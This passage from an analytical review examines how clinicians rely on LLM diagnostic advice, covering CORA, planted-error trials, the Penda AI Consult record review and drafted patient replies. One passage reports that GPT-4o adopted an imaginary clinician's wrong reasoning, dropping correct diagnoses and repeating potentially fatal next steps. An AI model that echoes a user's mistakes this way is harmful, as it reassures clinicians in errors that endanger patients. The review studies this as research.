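The two rates add up to 129%, so the physicians had some ability to tell good advice from bad. But they rejected more than a third of the corrections they needed, and gave up a correct answer in about a third of the cases where CORA gave a wrong one. The second figure is imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for relative self-reliance runs from 51% to 78%.

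In 44 of the remaining decisions, the physician's first answer and CORA's were both wrong, and no physician switched to the right answer. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate CORA's effect from the effect of thinking again. If thinking again had fixed many mistakes, some of these 44 answers should have improved. But these questions may have been unusually hard, or CORA's wrong answer may have discouraged further thought. In the other 473 decisions, the physician's first answer and CORA's were both right, and physicians switched to a wrong answer six times.

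The 11.8-point gain in accuracy is therefore the net result of 110 corrected mistakes and 23 new ones, 17 of which followed wrong advice. Complete deference would also have scored higher on accuracy. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, so the physicians would have scored 87.5% if they had copied it every time, instead of the 82.6% they achieved. But they would have caught none of CORA's errors, and their relative self-reliance would have been zero.

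### Citations and explanations

Developers add citations to a model's answers partly so that clinicians can check the answers. Chanda and colleagues split both reliance rates by whether the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

| Rate | A citation seemed to support the answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
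| Relative self-reliance | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a citation seemed to support CORA's advice, physicians accepted 77% of the corrections they needed but also abandoned 65% of the correct answers that CORA contradicted. When no citation seemed supportive, they rarely abandoned a correct answer but missed about two thirds of the corrections they needed.

Paying attention to citations was reasonable. When most of the physicians rating a question thought that at least one citation supported the answer, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they did not. But a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, so a clinician who checks only whether the source is on topic may feel that the answer has been verified when it has not.

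The table doesn't prove that citations caused the deference. Physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found it convincing, or who doubted their own, may have been more likely to judge that the citations supported it. The researchers told them to judge the citations separately from the answer, but people can't always do that. The study also had no group without citations, and the most worrying figure is based on 23 decisions. Chanda and colleagues propose a better test that would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, only match its topic or contradict it, and also with no passages.

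In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomised what accompanied the advice. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with scans. A control group worked without a model. The other three groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, at the top of a list of five possible diagnoses, or with step-by-step reasoning. The group that saw step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group. Neither of the other two groups was clearly more accurate than the control group.

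The results for wrong diagnoses only partly support the researchers' suggestion that radiologists could follow the model's step-by-step reasoning and spot its flaws. Radiologists gave the model's wrong diagnosis in 30% of cases with this reasoning, compared with 25% to 31% with little or no explanation, so the reasoning seems to have offered no extra protection against bad advice. When the model gave a list of five diagnoses, 63% to 80% of answers matched the wrong diagnosis at the top. Such a list may look complete and discourage radiologists from considering other diagnoses.

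Some of the advantage also came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, but its first choice on the list was right in only 13. The step-by-step group therefore had wrong advice to resist in four cases, and the list group in seven. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all three forms of advice were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had an advantage. Because each radiologist answered each case only once, some of the errors that matched the advice were probably mistakes the radiologist would have made alone.

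Other experiments suggest that explanations are not a reliable safeguard against biased advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that biased LLM answers sharply reduced the benefit of assistance to less experienced doctors, and that adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy even when the recommendations included visual explanations.

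### Planting the errors

CORA's physicians made 736 decisions, but they received wrong advice after a correct first answer in only 48 of them. Researchers can collect such decisions much faster by writing the wrong advice themselves.

Qazi and colleagues gave physicians correct and incorrect advice in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the summer of 2025 they enrolled 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, conventional sources, or neither. The researchers gave one group unmodified recommendations and inserted errors into the other group's recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants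 in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. Under the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), answers receive points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that support or oppose each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

| Outcome | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
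|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These large losses understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because they are averaged over all six cases and the groups saw different advice in only three. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the loss in the cases with errors was about 28 points on the reasoning score and 37 points on the top diagnosis. Physicians who never opened ChatGPT's advice presumably lost nothing, so the loss was probably greater among those who read it.

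Automation bias accounts for only part of that loss. Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial compared wrong advice with correct advice and had no group working without the model. Suppose 100 physicians face a case that 70 of them would get right alone, and they respond to advice as CORA's physicians did. About 89 end up right with correct advice, and about 45 with wrong advice. Of the 44 physicians who make up the difference, 25 gave up a right answer, while the other 19 were already wrong and missed the help that correct advice would have given them. Recording a first answer for each case and reporting the two reliance rates would separate these effects.

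The trial also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. It does show that wrong advice could still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. It doesn't establish that people defer to machines in particular. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label, so clinicians might make the same mistakes when a confident colleague gives them wrong advice.

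In a second trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way of reducing the problem. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on 72 physicians with AI training who each assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. This time, the recommendations shown to both groups contained deliberate errors in three cases. The treatment group also saw two cues. The first showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set general expectations. The second showed an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on the average of ratings from three LLMs of different families.

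Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because everyone had the same advice, this difference comes from how physicians used it. But the researchers tested both cues together, so the result doesn't show whether the traffic light would have had the same effect without the general reminder. The scores are also averages over six cases, so the difference could come from rejecting more wrong advice or accepting more correct advice.

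The colours in this trial showed how other models graded the advice, whereas those in AI Consult version 2 show how the model grades the clinician's work. The trial's method works only if the grading models detect the error. They may do so easily when a researcher has altered a sound recommendation, but less easily when ChatGPT has made a mistake that they would also make. If they gave that mistake a green light, physicians could trust the advice more than they would have without any cue.

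### Trials that randomise access

A simpler trial gives some physicians a model and compares their scores with those of physicians without one. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran the best-known early example in late 2023, with 50 US physicians and GPT-4. They planted no errors in GPT-4's advice. The median score per case was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, an adjusted difference of 2 points that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

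That result might mean that physicians ignored the model, or that they accepted some good suggestions and some bad ones and the effects cancelled out. If a model helps physicians correct 20 wrong diagnoses and leads them to abandon 20 right ones, their average accuracy doesn't change. The saved transcripts show that the physicians used GPT-4, but the trial did not record what each would have answered without it. Under-reliance seems more likely because the model did so well alone, but average accuracy isn't enough to confirm it.

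In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases with a customised GPT-4 that compared its analysis with the clinician's and criticised both. They randomised 70 US physicians to see the model's opinion either before or after forming their own. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the model's opinion first and 82% when they saw it second. The baseline was 75%, the second group's score before seeing the model's opinion.

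Because that group recorded a first answer, the researchers could compare scores before and after the physician consulted the model in each case. The score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 (about 8% of the total), and did not change in most of the rest. Reporting only the average improvement would leave out the declines. These counts are not reliance rates, since Everett and colleagues did not sort the cases by whether the model's advice was right. A score might fall because the physician followed a bad suggestion or misread a good one.

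Physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second. But the physicians who saw it first never gave an independent answer, so nobody can tell which of their errors came from the model. A hospital might reasonably prefer to show the model's opinion first, but it would then lose the most direct way to measure over-reliance.

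### From written cases to clinics

Experimenters choose how often the advice is wrong, and that choice can determine whether the tool appears to help. The table shows the result for 10,000 cases, assuming that clinicians working alone are right in 70% of cases, whether or not the model is right, and that they respond to advice as CORA's physicians did.

| Share of advice that is correct | Mistakes corrected | New mistakes | Net change in right answers |
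|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 965 | 1,240 | −275 |
| 80% | 1,544 | 496 | +1,048 |
| 95% | 1,833 | 124 | +1,709 |

The clinicians behave identically in all three rows, but the model lowers their accuracy when less than about 56% of its advice is correct. The loss of accuracy in a trial where half the advice is wrong therefore does not predict the effect in a clinic where the model is usually right. The reliance rates are more likely to be similar in both settings, because each is calculated only from cases with correct advice or only from cases with wrong advice.

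How clinicians respond to wrong advice probably depends on how often they see it. They may become suspicious if errors are frequent and stop checking if errors are rare. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Clinicians might rely even more on a tool that has been right for months, in which case experiments with frequent errors would underestimate over-reliance.

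Clinicians can still accept wrong advice when errors are frequent. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, showed 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, 21 recommendations each, of which 11 were wrong. After every case, the participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct. They still accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%). They reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, by about three quarters of a point on a seven-point scale, but often accepted them anyway, so a survey about trust would be a poor substitute for recording decisions. The participants didn't give their own answer before seeing each recommendation, so some may have accepted wrong advice because it agreed with what they already thought.

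Experiments also make clinicians attend to the advice. CORA's physicians had to rate every citation before they could give a final answer, and they had no patient waiting. In a clinic, many clinicians skim the advice or never open it. Agweyu and colleagues found no change attributable to the model in 62% of consultations during live use in Kenya. Making clinicians attend to the advice probably raises relative AI reliance, since they can't accept a correction they haven't read. The effect on self-reliance is harder to predict, because inattentive clinicians will miss some bad advice altogether but may examine the rest less carefully.

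Recording a first answer may change behaviour, because people can be reluctant to abandon an answer they have just given. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, reduced this problem by leaving two weeks between the two answers. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and later with predictions from an image-analysis system. But people's estimates vary over two weeks even without advice, and some of that variation will look like reliance.

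The experts had limited time for half the images, as they often do at work. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct estimates for wrong advice more often, but when they did so under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth. Rosbach and colleagues put the overall rate of such reversals at about 7%, compared with 35% in the CORA study. Different denominators could explain much of the gap. CORA's physicians gave up 17 right answers after wrong advice, which is 35% of the 48 cases where that could happen but only 2.3% of all 736 decisions.

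The cases are also often unrepresentative. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family physicians interview simulated patients by voice, with or without diagnostic suggestions on the screen. They chose difficult cases. The suggestions increased the share of consultations in which the correct diagnosis was among the physician's top three from 62.3% to 74.6%. The benefit was concentrated in the harder cases, and in the easiest quarter physicians did 7.7 points worse with the suggestions. This analysis was exploratory and its result may not replicate, but routine primary care consists largely of easier cases, so an average gain measured on difficult cases could be a poor predictor of the effect in routine care.

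Most experiments also last only about an hour. Clinicians who use a tool every day may learn which of its suggestions to distrust, or they may gradually stop thinking for themselves. An experiment with six cases can't show which happens. Physicians working from written cases also can't examine or question the patient to settle a doubt, and they don't have to explain a misdiagnosis to a patient.

Planted advice is fixed, whereas a real model reacts to what the clinician writes, and this may be the most neglected difference between them. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 21 configurations on 61 published hospital cases. Adding reasoning from an imaginary clinician who had not thought of the correct diagnosis lowered the share of answers that included it by an average of 5.4 percentage points.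 For GPT-4o, the model that AI Consult has used, the drop was 29.8 points. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the clinician's suggested next steps that expert raters thought could lead to death. Some newer models were much more resistant, and Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses hardly changed.

If a model adopts the clinician's mistakes, its wrong advice will often reach clinicians who are already wrong. Neither reliance rate counts these cases, but the model may still do harm by reassuring a clinician who would otherwise have had doubts. An experiment could measure this harm by showing some clinicians advice that confirms their mistake and letting others reconsider without advice.

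### Why plant errors at all

Researchers plant errors because observing clinicians with real advice can't isolate the causal effect of wrong advice. Models tend to make mistakes on difficult or badly documented cases, where clinicians also make mistakes. If clinicians do worse when the model is wrong, the difficulty of the case could explain it as easily as the advice. In experiments with planted errors, two groups of clinicians see the same case and are randomly assigned correct or incorrect advice, so the difficulty of the case can't explain a difference between them. Researchers could not ethically plant errors in advice used to treat real patients.

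This is a good argument for running such experiments. The trial by Qazi and colleagues is convincing evidence that wrong advice can mislead trained physicians, but it doesn't show how often that happens in practice. Errors that a researcher inserts may be easier to notice than a model's own, which usually fit the rest of its answer, or harder to notice if the researcher picks the most tempting wrong diagnosis.

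Researchers can also estimate the effect without planting wrong advice. Cusacovich and colleagues used their tool's own errors, and ran the tool even when physicians could not see its suggestions, so they could compare wrong suggestions that were shown with wrong ones that were hidden. Physicians put the tool's wrong leading diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see it and in 19 of 47 (40%) when they could not. After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3 to 37), so the study was too small to establish that showing the suggestion had any effect.

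The method needs far more cases than planting errors does, because researchers have to wait for the model to be wrong. With a tool that errs 5% of the time, they would need about 1,000 consultations to collect 50 errors. But the errors are real, and the method could be used in a clinic without deliberately misleading clinicians. It also gives a rough estimate of how much agreement with wrong suggestions is coincidence. Based on how often physicians made the same errors when the suggestions were hidden, about 21 of the 29 matching errors would have happened anyway. Someone with only the records of those 51 consultations could have counted all 29 as cases where physicians adopted harmful advice.

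## Reviewing the records of consultations that used the tool

Records from working clinics show the mistakes a model made with real patients and the decisions of clinicians who did not know that anyone would study their choices. Agweyu and colleagues used such records to evaluate version 1 of AI Consult, which gave advice only on request. Thirty Kenyan physicians read 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024. The most worrying finding was that clinicians seemed to follow harmful advice more readily than helpful advice, but the comparison behind this finding is weaker than the percentages make it look.

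The review was retrospective, although Sivanathan and colleagues call the study prospective. Penda advertised for the physicians on 30 January 2025, four months after the last consultation.

### Which consultations the physicians read

Clinicians used the tool in 36,670 of Penda's 78,366 consultations in those three months. A consultation was eligible for the review only if the clinician had chosen the "comprehensive" prompt, which returned several paragraphs on possible diagnoses, tests, treatment and gaps in the history. Agweyu and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,500 eligible consultations, with each age group represented in proportion. They set aside 30 records to test the raters and dropped one routine follow-up visit.

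Results from a random sample apply only to the consultations it was drawn from, which were a small part of the tool's use. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, analysed Penda's system logs and gathered the views of 42 staff. By their counts, only about 11% of uses between July and September were recorded under the comprehensive prompt alone, and another 16% under a mixture of prompts. Most clinicians preferred a one-paragraph summary, though one said the comprehensive version was better for learning and for complex cases.

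The 7.8% rate of potentially harmful advice therefore applies to long answers, which may have been responses to harder questions. Short answers may contain fewer bad suggestions but omit more necessary warnings, so the rate for the more popular prompt could be lower or higher.

The published confidence interval for the rate is also too narrow. Consultations by the same clinician tend to resemble one another, so the 1,469 consultations provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones would. Agweyu and colleagues planned for this by assuming a design effect of 2, which makes the sample equivalent to about 735 independent consultations, but they calculated their intervals without it. Including it widens the interval from 6.5–9.3% to about 5.9–9.8%.

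### First note, advice and final note

For each consultation, the physicians compared the clinician's note at the first request for advice, the model's reply, and the final note. They called a change "LLM-induced" only if it matched something specific in the reply and differed from the first note. They classified all other changes separately.

Suppose the clinical officer in the invented case writes "urinary infection", the model suggests a pregnancy test, and the final note includes the test. This would count as an LLM-induced change even if the officer had already meant to order the test and clicked the button before typing it. If the reply instead made the officer think of pregnancy and order an ultrasound scan that the model had not mentioned, the change would not count.

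The rule can therefore overestimate or underestimate the model's contribution. Overestimates seem more likely, because many first notes were probably unfinished. Obong'o and colleagues found that clinicians used the tool at several points in a visit, sometimes after taking the history and sometimes to interpret test results.

Abaluck and colleagues point out that retrospective review mainly tests whether a record is internally consistent, and can't account for what the clinician missed or chose not to record. If the officer never asks when the woman had her last period, a rater may notice the omission but can't know that she would have said seven weeks ago.

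The table shows how the physicians' judgements about risk divide the 1,469 consultations.

| What happened | Consultations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No risk in the first note, and none introduced | 803 | 55% |
| The clinician continued with a risky plan from the first note | 420 | 29% |
| The model's advice fully or partly reduced a risk in the first note | 118 | 8% |
| The model gave potentially harmful advice | 115 | 8% |
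| A change unrelated to the advice introduced a risk | 13 | 1% |

Agweyu and colleagues at one point call the 115 cases "LLM-induced harmful action", but clinicians did not act on the harmful advice in 48 of them.

### Near-perfect marks and 115 harmful replies

The physicians judged that 1,455 replies (99%) aligned with local clinical guidelines, counting both "yes" and "mostly" as aligned. Only 14 replies were judged not aligned, so at least 101 of the 115 potentially harmful replies were counted as aligned. A reply several paragraphs long can follow the guidelines in most respects and still recommend one wrong drug.

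The physicians gave similar marks on other questions, finding new suggestions about management in 99% of replies and appropriate priorities in 99%. Because nearly every reply passed, these questions did little to separate good advice from bad.

Hallucinations, which the study defined as fabricated or clinically inaccurate information, appeared in 50 replies (3.4%). Agweyu and colleagues later sorted them using the physicians' comments. In 14, the model misread a drug name or an abbreviation. For example, it expanded "FGC", which the clinician had used for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". Eight replies contradicted the note, and eight misinterpreted a measurement. One of these measurements was an oxygen saturation of 95%, which the model flagged as abnormal although lower readings are expected at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. For the remaining 20, the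 comments did not explain the problem well enough to classify it.

A low hallucination rate is weak evidence that replies are safe. At least 65 of the potentially harmful replies contained no hallucination, since there were only 50 hallucinations in total. The most common faults in the potentially harmful replies were an inappropriate drug (54 replies), a missing critical diagnosis (37) and a wrong diagnosis (17). Some replies had more than one fault.

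The physicians also found major gaps or misleading statements in the diagnostic reasoning of 24 replies. In one, the model failed to suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in her lower right abdomen. This real case closely resembles the invented one.

Agweyu and colleagues describe three cases in more detail. Two were mentioned earlier. In one, a clinician overrode unsafe advice, and in the other, a different clinician followed harmful advice. In the third case, the model's output reflected the wording of its prompt rather than what the patient needed. This kind of fault can recur with many patients because the tool uses the same prompt for all of them, but a developer may be able to remove it by rewriting a sentence of the prompt. The harm rate counts it the same way as an isolated mistake about one patient.

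The physicians also found many risks in the clinicians' own notes, especially the low-quality ones. They had safety concerns about 14% of the first notes they rated as high quality and 63% of those they rated as totally inadequate. Worse care probably explains some of the difference, but a sparse note also makes good care look unsafe.

### The notes that did not change

The physicians found no LLM-induced change in 917 consultations (62%), minor changes in 358 (24%) and major changes in 194 (13%). Agweyu and colleagues say in their abstract that clinicians did not modify the documentation in the 917, but the rule for identifying changes excludes edits unrelated to the advice, so clinicians may have edited some of these notes in other ways.

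Clinicians changed the treatment plan most often, in 79% of the 552 consultations with an LLM-induced change. They changed the list of possible diagnoses in 33% and the tests in 18%. In a typical minor change, the clinician kept the same diagnosis and treatment for a two-year-old with a cold but adjusted the dose of the antihistamine cetirizine to suit the child's age.

One major change involved a child with a cough and abdominal pain. The first note had no bowel-related diagnosis. The model's reply highlighted long-standing soiling and possible constipation, and the clinician then examined the child, added the diagnosis, and planned laxatives, changes in diet and a toilet routine. This is one of the more persuasive examples of reliance because the final plan contained far more than a phrase copied from the reply.

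An unchanged note may mean that the clinician ignored the advice, disagreed with it, or found that it confirmed the plan. The clinician may also have followed the advice without recording it, for example by warning a mother about signs of dehydration. The clearest evidence that clinicians used the tool too little comes from 362 consultations in which the first note contained a risk, the model gave helpful guidance about it, and the clinician continued with the risky plan.

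The clinicians' own ratings gave a very different impression. Obong'o and colleagues report that clinicians rated 31% of the model's responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between February and October 2024, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. The ratings were voluntary and drawn from responses to all prompts. Still, clinicians evidently approved of much advice that they did not use, and they gave few of the harmful replies a thumbs-down.

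### Did clinicians prefer harmful advice?

The final note reflected the model's harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases, fully in 25 and partly in 42. The model's advice reduced an existing risk in 118 cases, fully in 67 and partly in 51. (In the abstract, Agweyu and colleagues describe all 118 as fully mitigated, but their results give the split. That 67 appears twice is a coincidence.)

The helpful cases outnumber the harmful ones by nearly two to one, but the model gave helpful advice much more often than harmful advice. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice (58%) than on helpful advice (22%).

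The 22% matches 118 divided by 547, the number of first notes with any safety concern. The paper describes it as a share of the instances in which the model gave beneficial advice, but the model did not give helpful advice about all 547 notes. A denominator closer to that description is 480, the sum of the 118 cases where the advice reduced a risk and the 362 where the clinician did not follow it.

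| What it measures | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Risks reduced, among all first notes with a concern | 118 ÷ 547 | 22% |
| Risks reduced, where the model gave helpful advice | 118 ÷ 480 | 25% |
| Risks fully removed, where the model gave helpful advice | 67 ÷ 480 | 14% |
| Harmful advice fully or partly in the final note | 67 ÷ 115 | 58% |
| Harmful advice fully in the final note | 25 ÷ 115 | 22% |

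The gap remains whichever denominator is used. It is 33 points (25% against 58%) if partial cases count and eight points (14% against 22%) if they don't. The arithmetic therefore doesn't overturn the conclusion, but there are other problems.

More seriously, the two rates count different kinds of behaviour. Suppose the officer's first note lists a urinary infection and an antibiotic, and the model endorses that plan. The final note will contain the harmful advice even though the officer has changed nothing. If the model instead recommends a pregnancy test, the officer has to read the reply, agree with it, edit the plan and order the test before it counts as a reduced risk. An officer who never reads either reply would be recorded as adopting the harmful advice and ignoring the helpful advice.

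Endorsements of this kind seem to have been common. Agweyu and colleagues audited the major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a mistake already in the clinician's first note. The 37 harmful replies that left out a critical diagnosis raise the same difficulty, because the final note will "reflect" the omission unless the clinician thinks of the diagnosis on their own.

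The types of error also fit this explanation, because the most common ones in the harmful replies were also the most common in the clinicians' first notes: inappropriate drugs, then missing diagnoses, then wrong diagnoses. The model may have been repeating the clinicians' mistakes, although the same decisions could have been difficult for both.

For example, suppose that 51 of the 115 harmful replies (44%) only endorsed the existing plan or left something out, and that the physicians counted all 51 as adopted. Clinicians would then have adopted 16 of the other 64 replies (25%), the same rate as for helpful advice. If more than 51 replies were of this kind and all were counted as adopted, clinicians would have been less likely to follow harmful advice that asked them to change something than to follow helpful advice.

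Nobody has reported the true number. The audit covered only the 37 major concerns, not the 78 minor ones, and the physicians may not have counted every endorsement as adopted. The published ratings should allow a partial check. If a physician recorded that the harmful advice was in the final note but found no LLM-induced change, the advice must have matched what the clinician had already written or left out. Counting those cases would show how much of the 58% required no action from the clinician.

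Experimental evidence also gives some reason to doubt that clinicians prefer bad advice. The physicians in CORA were much more likely to accept a correction they needed than to give up a right answer for wrong advice. But they were answering multiple-choice questions about skin disease, and Kenyan clinical officers with a queue of patients may behave differently. For instance, a busy clinician may find it easier to add an unnecessary drug than to repeat an examination.

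An endorsement can still cause harm by reassuring a clinician who would otherwise have reconsidered a bad plan. The 58% figure does not show whether Penda needed a model that challenges bad plans more often, which would address false reassurance, or a change in how clinicians judge what they read, which would address a preference for harmful advice.

### What it means that no patient came to harm

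Whenever the physicians flagged potentially harmful advice, Penda's quality team examined the patient's follow-up records and any incident reports. The team found no adverse outcome that resulted from the advice, a finding that Sivanathan and colleagues repeat alongside the adoption rate. But clinicians adopted the advice in only 67 cases, too few to rule out a substantial risk.

If each patient whose clinician adopted harmful advice has a probability p of injury, the chance that none of n such patients is injured is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

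upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact formula. The approximation is called the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (Loke, Price and Herxheimer, 2007) recommends it for samples of more than 30.

For 67 patients, the upper limit on the injury rate is 4.4% by the exact formula and 4.5% by the rule of three, so the data are compatible with an injury to about one in 23 of these patients. If only the 25 patients whose clinicians fully adopted the advice were at risk, the limit rises to 11.3%. If the true rate were one in 50, there would be about a one in four chance of finding no injuries among 67 patients.

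The review found no injuries in 1,469 consultations, which puts the upper limit on the risk of injury at about 0.2% per consultation. Across all 36,670 consultations that used the tool in those three months, that limit would correspond to about 75 injured patients, if the other prompts carried the same risk. Nothing suggests that the number was close to that high, but the review can't rule it out.

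These limits also assume that Penda's team would have found every injury. Loke and colleagues advise readers who see a report of no events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Active methods, such as going through a checklist with each patient, find substantially more adverse events than waiting for reports. Penda's incident reports depend on a staff member raising a concern, so a patient who got worse and went to another hospital might never appear in them.

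Penda also calls patients eight days after a visit as part of routine care. In the 2025 rollout of version 2, Korom and colleagues got answers from only about 38.5% of patients. If Penda's checks in 2024 could detect only that share of injuries, the upper limit for the 67 adopted cases would rise from 4.4% to about 11%. The actual detection rate in 2024 is unknown and may have been higher for serious injuries than for mild ones.

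### The earlier audit

Penda's quality team found no unsafe replies among 99 cases in its earlier audit of version 1. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% for the rate of unsafe advice, well below the 7.8% that physicians found later.

A narrower definition of harm doesn't seem to explain the gap. The audit's lowest score, "actively harmful", covered inappropriate diagnoses, advice to perform unnecessary tests, and treatment plans that did not suit local conditions. The 7.8% figure is probably the better estimate, because it comes from far more cases and from physicians Penda recruited for the task.

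Both reviews found that clinicians left much good advice unused. Penda's auditors noted many cases in which a clinician did not act on correct, practical feedback. Korom and colleagues say that the audit gave Penda the confidence to develop the tool further and try it more widely. The finding of no unsafe replies therefore influenced this decision, although the audit could not have ruled out a rate of one unsafe reply in 40.

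### Clinicians chose when to ask

Clinicians requested advice much more often in some clinics than in others. In July 2024, they used the tool in 29% of consultations at Penda's Zimmerman clinic and 54% at Kawangware. By September, the share had reached 81% at Kangemi. Among the staff whom Obong'o and colleagues interviewed, 18 relied on the tool for several kinds of task, six used it only for complex or unclear cases, and ten used it occasionally, often to confirm a decision.

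If clinicians saved the tool for difficult patients, both they and the model had more chances to make mistakes than in an average visit, so the rates of risky notes and harmful advice would be higher than for Penda's patients as a whole. If clinicians asked only for confirmation, they had usually made up their minds already, which may partly explain why 62% of consultations had no LLM-induced change.

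A clinician who is confident but wrong has no reason to ask the tool for advice, and Obong'o and colleagues warn that overconfident clinicians tend to underuse tools that give advice only on request. Any mistakes of this kind are among the 41,696 consultations without advice, none of which the physicians read. The review therefore can't show how many errors the tool might have caught if it had given advice without being asked, or how much more harmful advice clinicians would then have seen.

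### No comparison group

Agweyu and colleagues had no similar consultations without the tool, so they had to compare each final note with the first note from the same visit. But notes also change during a visit because test results arrive, the patient remembers something, or the clinician fills in what was missing. In 13 cases, a change unrelated to the model's advice introduced a risk, so clinicians did revise plans without its prompting, and they presumably improved some plans in the same way.

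Some of those improvements will have matched the advice by coincidence, especially since each reply ran to several paragraphs and covered tests, diagnoses and treatment. In one consultation, the clinician first diagnosed a 25-year-old woman with only rhinitis. The model flagged signs of anaemia in her blood count and suggested iron deficiency, which the clinician added to the final note. The model may well have prompted this, but the blood count was already in the record, and the clinician might have looked at it again anyway before she left.

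Even a modest rate of self-correction could account for many of the reduced risks. The physicians identified 538 consultations in which the clinician either continued with a risky plan or changed it in line with the advice. If the clinician would have corrected the plan without help in 10% of these consultations, and those corrections happened to match the model's reply, then about 54 of the 118 reduced risks would not be due to the tool. That would leave 64, slightly fewer than the 67 cases in which the final note reflected harmful advice.

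The harmful count would also shrink, because many of the wrong treatments that the model endorsed would have been in the final note anyway. In the Spanish experiment with simulated patients, most of the errors that matched the tool's advice would have happened without it, judging by the consultations where the advice was hidden. The Kenyan records contain no hidden advice, so they can't be used to correct either count in this way. Agweyu and colleagues therefore treat the 118 and the 67 as descriptions of what changed within a visit, and call for a controlled study of whether patients benefit.

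## What clinicians' edits to model text reveal

At Penda, clinicians wrote the first note and the model commented on it. At several large US health systems, an LLM instead drafts the reply to a patient's message, and the clinician edits it, sends it as it is or starts again. Researchers can then see which words the clinician changed, but they don't have an answer the clinician wrote before seeing the draft, which they need to measure reliance.

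### Four measures

The *share used* is the proportion of drafts that clinicians choose to work from. In Epic, a widely used patient record system, they can click "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply", and researchers usually count the first choice. The *share sent unedited* is the proportion of drafts that clinicians send to the patient unchanged. *Edit distance* is the smallest number of character or word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the final reply. A *change in clinical meaning* is an edit that alters what the patient is told to do or to believe about the illness. Software can calculate the first three, but a person or another model must judge the last.

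*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of drafted replies, seven of them in working record systems. In three of those seven, clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of drafts. In the 17.5% pilot, by Afshar and colleagues, the share later rose to 35.8%, but nurses had joined by then, so the increase may partly reflect who was using the tool.

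The share used also depends on the denominator. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the system logs of 75 health professionals in New York and reported that they used 19.4% of drafts. The system drafted a reply to every message, although 80% of messages received no response. If a similar system drafted replies to 1,000 messages and clinicians answered 200 of them, starting from the draft in 40 cases, the share used would be 20% of replies but 4% of drafts.
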